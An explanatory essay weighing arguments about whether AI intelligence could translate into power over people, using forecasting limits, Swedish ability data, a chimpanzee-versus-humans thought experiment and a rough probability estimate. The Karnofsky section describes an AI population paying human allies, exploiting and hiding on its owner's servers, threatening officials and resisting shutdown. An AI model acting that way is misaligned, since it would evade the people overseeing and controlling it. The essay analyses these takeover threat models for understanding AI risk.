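An AI system might think better than everyone else and still have little power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this distinction between intelligence and power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They believe human limitations matter less in most real-world tasks than they do in chess. In many tasks, they think trained people are already close to the "irreducible error", the part that remains because events are partly random. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

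Barak and Edelman apply a similar idea to strategy. They think the world is too chaotic for plans that depend on long sequences of moves and countermoves. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every day, a forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1% will be off by about 100% after ten days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten more days.

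They also cite the ability scores of Swedish leaders. Mayors scored about 0.6 standard deviations above the average for Swedish men and members of parliament about 0.7, while doctors scored 1.2. If strategy rewarded intelligence as much as medicine does, one might expect leaders to be at least as intelligent as doctors. But medical schools select students for academic ability, while voters and company boards also look for other qualities. Chief executives' scores also rose with firm size, from 0.4 above average at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at those with 25 to 249 and 0.85 at those with at least 250, so the figures are poor evidence that ability is useless for running things.

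Yudkowsky calls the general mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". A fireproof suit won't save anyone near a supernova, even though the supernova's heat is finite. A limit on how well anyone can predict or plan is reassuring only if the advantage AI could still have within that limit is too small to be decisive.

A modest advantage can be decisive if there are enough chances to use it. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each of many independent contests, and whoever wins the most contests wins overall. That side wins overall about 84% of the time if there are 101 contests, and 99.9% of the time if there are 1,001. Investment firms make money on this principle. But if the outcome depends on one event, such as a single war, the chance is still only 55%. The contests that decide who holds power are also rarely independent, because the losing side can learn from its defeats or change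 the rules.

Amodei had already suggested a more precise question in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, just as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker, given its land and machinery. These returns are low when something else holds a task back, and his examples included slow experiments, missing data, laws and the limits of physics. He still expected very high returns in biology, where he thought AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

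Some of what an AI would need to know is not written down. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. No one at Zeiss knows the whole method, which consists of many small tricks spread across the staff, so rivals have been unable to steal it. Smith thinks AI could learn such methods quickly if workers wore cameras and sensors. He thinks it could also find regularities too complicated for any person to grasp, which he calls "cloud laws". His example is language, which AI models use fluently although nobody has reduced it to simple rules.

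These are good reasons to expect AI to make economies more productive, but weaker reasons to expect it to defeat people, because workers have to agree to wear the cameras. An AI trying to take control would lose much of its access to factories and laboratories as soon as people noticed.

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could avoid depending on people at all. It might work out how to design proteins with whatever functions it needs, and use them to build its own biological machinery and factories. If it could do this with little experimentation, most of the obstacles to operating without people would disappear. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and his argument relies heavily on the idea.

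Karnofsky relies on more ordinary methods. The main weakness of his AI population is that people could switch off its servers, so it would need computers that people couldn't or wouldn't shut down. It could earn money and pay human allies to rent property, find security flaws in its owner's servers and hide what it was doing, or threaten key officials. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since people struggle to persuade a dog to give up a bone despite being much smarter. But recruiting people doesn't take superhuman persuasion, since criminal organisations do it with wages and threats.

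People may also give AI control voluntarily. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to put AI in charge of more and more decisions, vehicles and weapons because it is profitable to do so. The AI's owners would then have given it most of the power it would otherwise have to gain through its intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is not very reassuring in that case, because an AI that commands an air force would be powerful even if it couldn't forecast elections better than people can.

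### A thousand chimpanzees against ten people

Yudkowsky's most common comparison is with chimpanzees. Even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that people can't reach the Moon. He thinks it is equally wrong to infer the limits of AI from the smartest people.

Barak and Edelman answer that people owe their success over chimpanzees mostly to passing on knowledge, and less to greater individual intelligence. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes experiments in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities, and cause and effect, but far better at learning from others. He also describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while trying to live on a local fern that is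 harmful unless properly prepared. The Yandruwandha people, who knew how to prepare it, lived well in the same place and kept the expedition's last survivor alive.

Nobody has tested whether a thousand chimpanzees or ten human adults would win if they competed for a forest over several years. Any answer is a guess, but guessing helps to show which premises matter.

| The ten people | Likely outcome |
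|---|---|
| Grew up without language or teaching | The chimpanzees win |
| Well-educated city dwellers without tools | Uncertain; the people may starve first |
| Hunter-gatherers who know the forest | The people win |
| The same hunter-gatherers, but ten others defend the chimpanzees | Depends on the two groups of people |

The people who grew up without language have the same kind of brain as the hunter-gatherers, but they lack fire, spears and any way to agree on a plan. The chimpanzees are stronger and outnumber them a hundred to one. High individual ability isn't enough to dominate the chimpanzees in this case, which counts against the idea that intelligence by itself leads to control.

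Ten people with inherited knowledge can beat a thousand chimpanzees, and another thousand chimpanzees would probably not change the result, because chimpanzees can't counter a trap that none of them understands. Their numbers would help only if they attacked before the people had made weapons. A more capable side may need time to use its advantage, and the less capable side can still win during that time.

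An AI model is more like the hunter-gatherers than like the people who grew up without language, because it learns from a large part of what humanity has written. It still lacks the kind of unwritten knowledge that Zeiss's staff have, much as the city dwellers lack knowledge of the forest. But it can pass on what it has learned far more easily than people can. A student needs years to learn part of what a teacher knows, while a copy of an AI model has all of the original's knowledge from the start.

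So Henrich's explanation of human success doesn't favour people over AI as clearly as Barak and Edelman suggest. It gives us less reason to fear a single isolated genius, but more reason to fear a large population of AI systems that share everything they learn.

People could also protect themselves in ways chimpanzees can't, by learning from an opponent, writing down what worked and teaching it to millions of others. Barak and Edelman compare this to a threshold in computing. Above a certain level of complexity, a computer can in principle carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People may likewise be able to understand anything an AI does, once somebody explains it in small enough steps. The comparison is weakest on time, because a person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years for 10^15 operations, and AI systems do many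 more than that every day.

In the last row of the table, the chimpanzees have people on their side. The result depends on whether these defenders are as capable as the attackers and stay loyal, and hardly at all on the chimpanzees' own intelligence. Many wild chimpanzees today survive in reserves that people guard against other people. People who relied on AI for their defence would be better off than these chimpanzees because they could inspect and retrain their defenders, but they would still depend on systems they might not fully understand.

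### Which premises the argument can do without

Karnofsky's version of the argument assumes only that AI is as capable as skilled people. Even if Chollet is right that people are already near the limit of intelligence, a very large population of fast AI copies could still outnumber and outproduce them. Karnofsky also doesn't have to show that groups of people can't make up for lower individual ability, because his AI isn't individually more capable than skilled people. His version does require the AI population to grow or to coordinate better than people do.

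An AI far more intelligent than people might not need many copies of itself to dominate them. A single system could win if it could invent decisive weapons or take over most of the world's computers, though it would probably make some copies anyway. This scenario requires that greater ability keeps helping far above the human level, and that people cannot make up the gap by working together.

Both versions require AI to have some way to gain control, though people could provide one by putting AI in charge of weapons and infrastructure. Both also require that people lack dependable AI of similar ability.

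The debate over a ceiling on intelligence has little effect on the conclusion, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose the five premises are independent and have probabilities of 50%, 80%, 90%, 50% and 50%, in order. The version based on quality needs the first two, which are both true with probability 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The version based on numbers needs the third, at 90%. The chance that at least one version has the premises it needs so far is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 94%. Both versions also need the last two premises, which lowers the probability to 0.94 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 24%.

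If Chollet convinces this person that ability stops helping at the human maximum, the result falls only to 23%. If Barak and Edelman convince the same person that the chance of people lacking comparable AI is 25% instead of 50%, it falls to 12%. The probabilities are invented, and the premises aren't independent, because an AI that improved very quickly would be both more capable and more likely to leave people without comparable AI. But as long as numbers alone could be enough, who has dependable AI matters more than whether machines can become far more intelligent than the smartest person.
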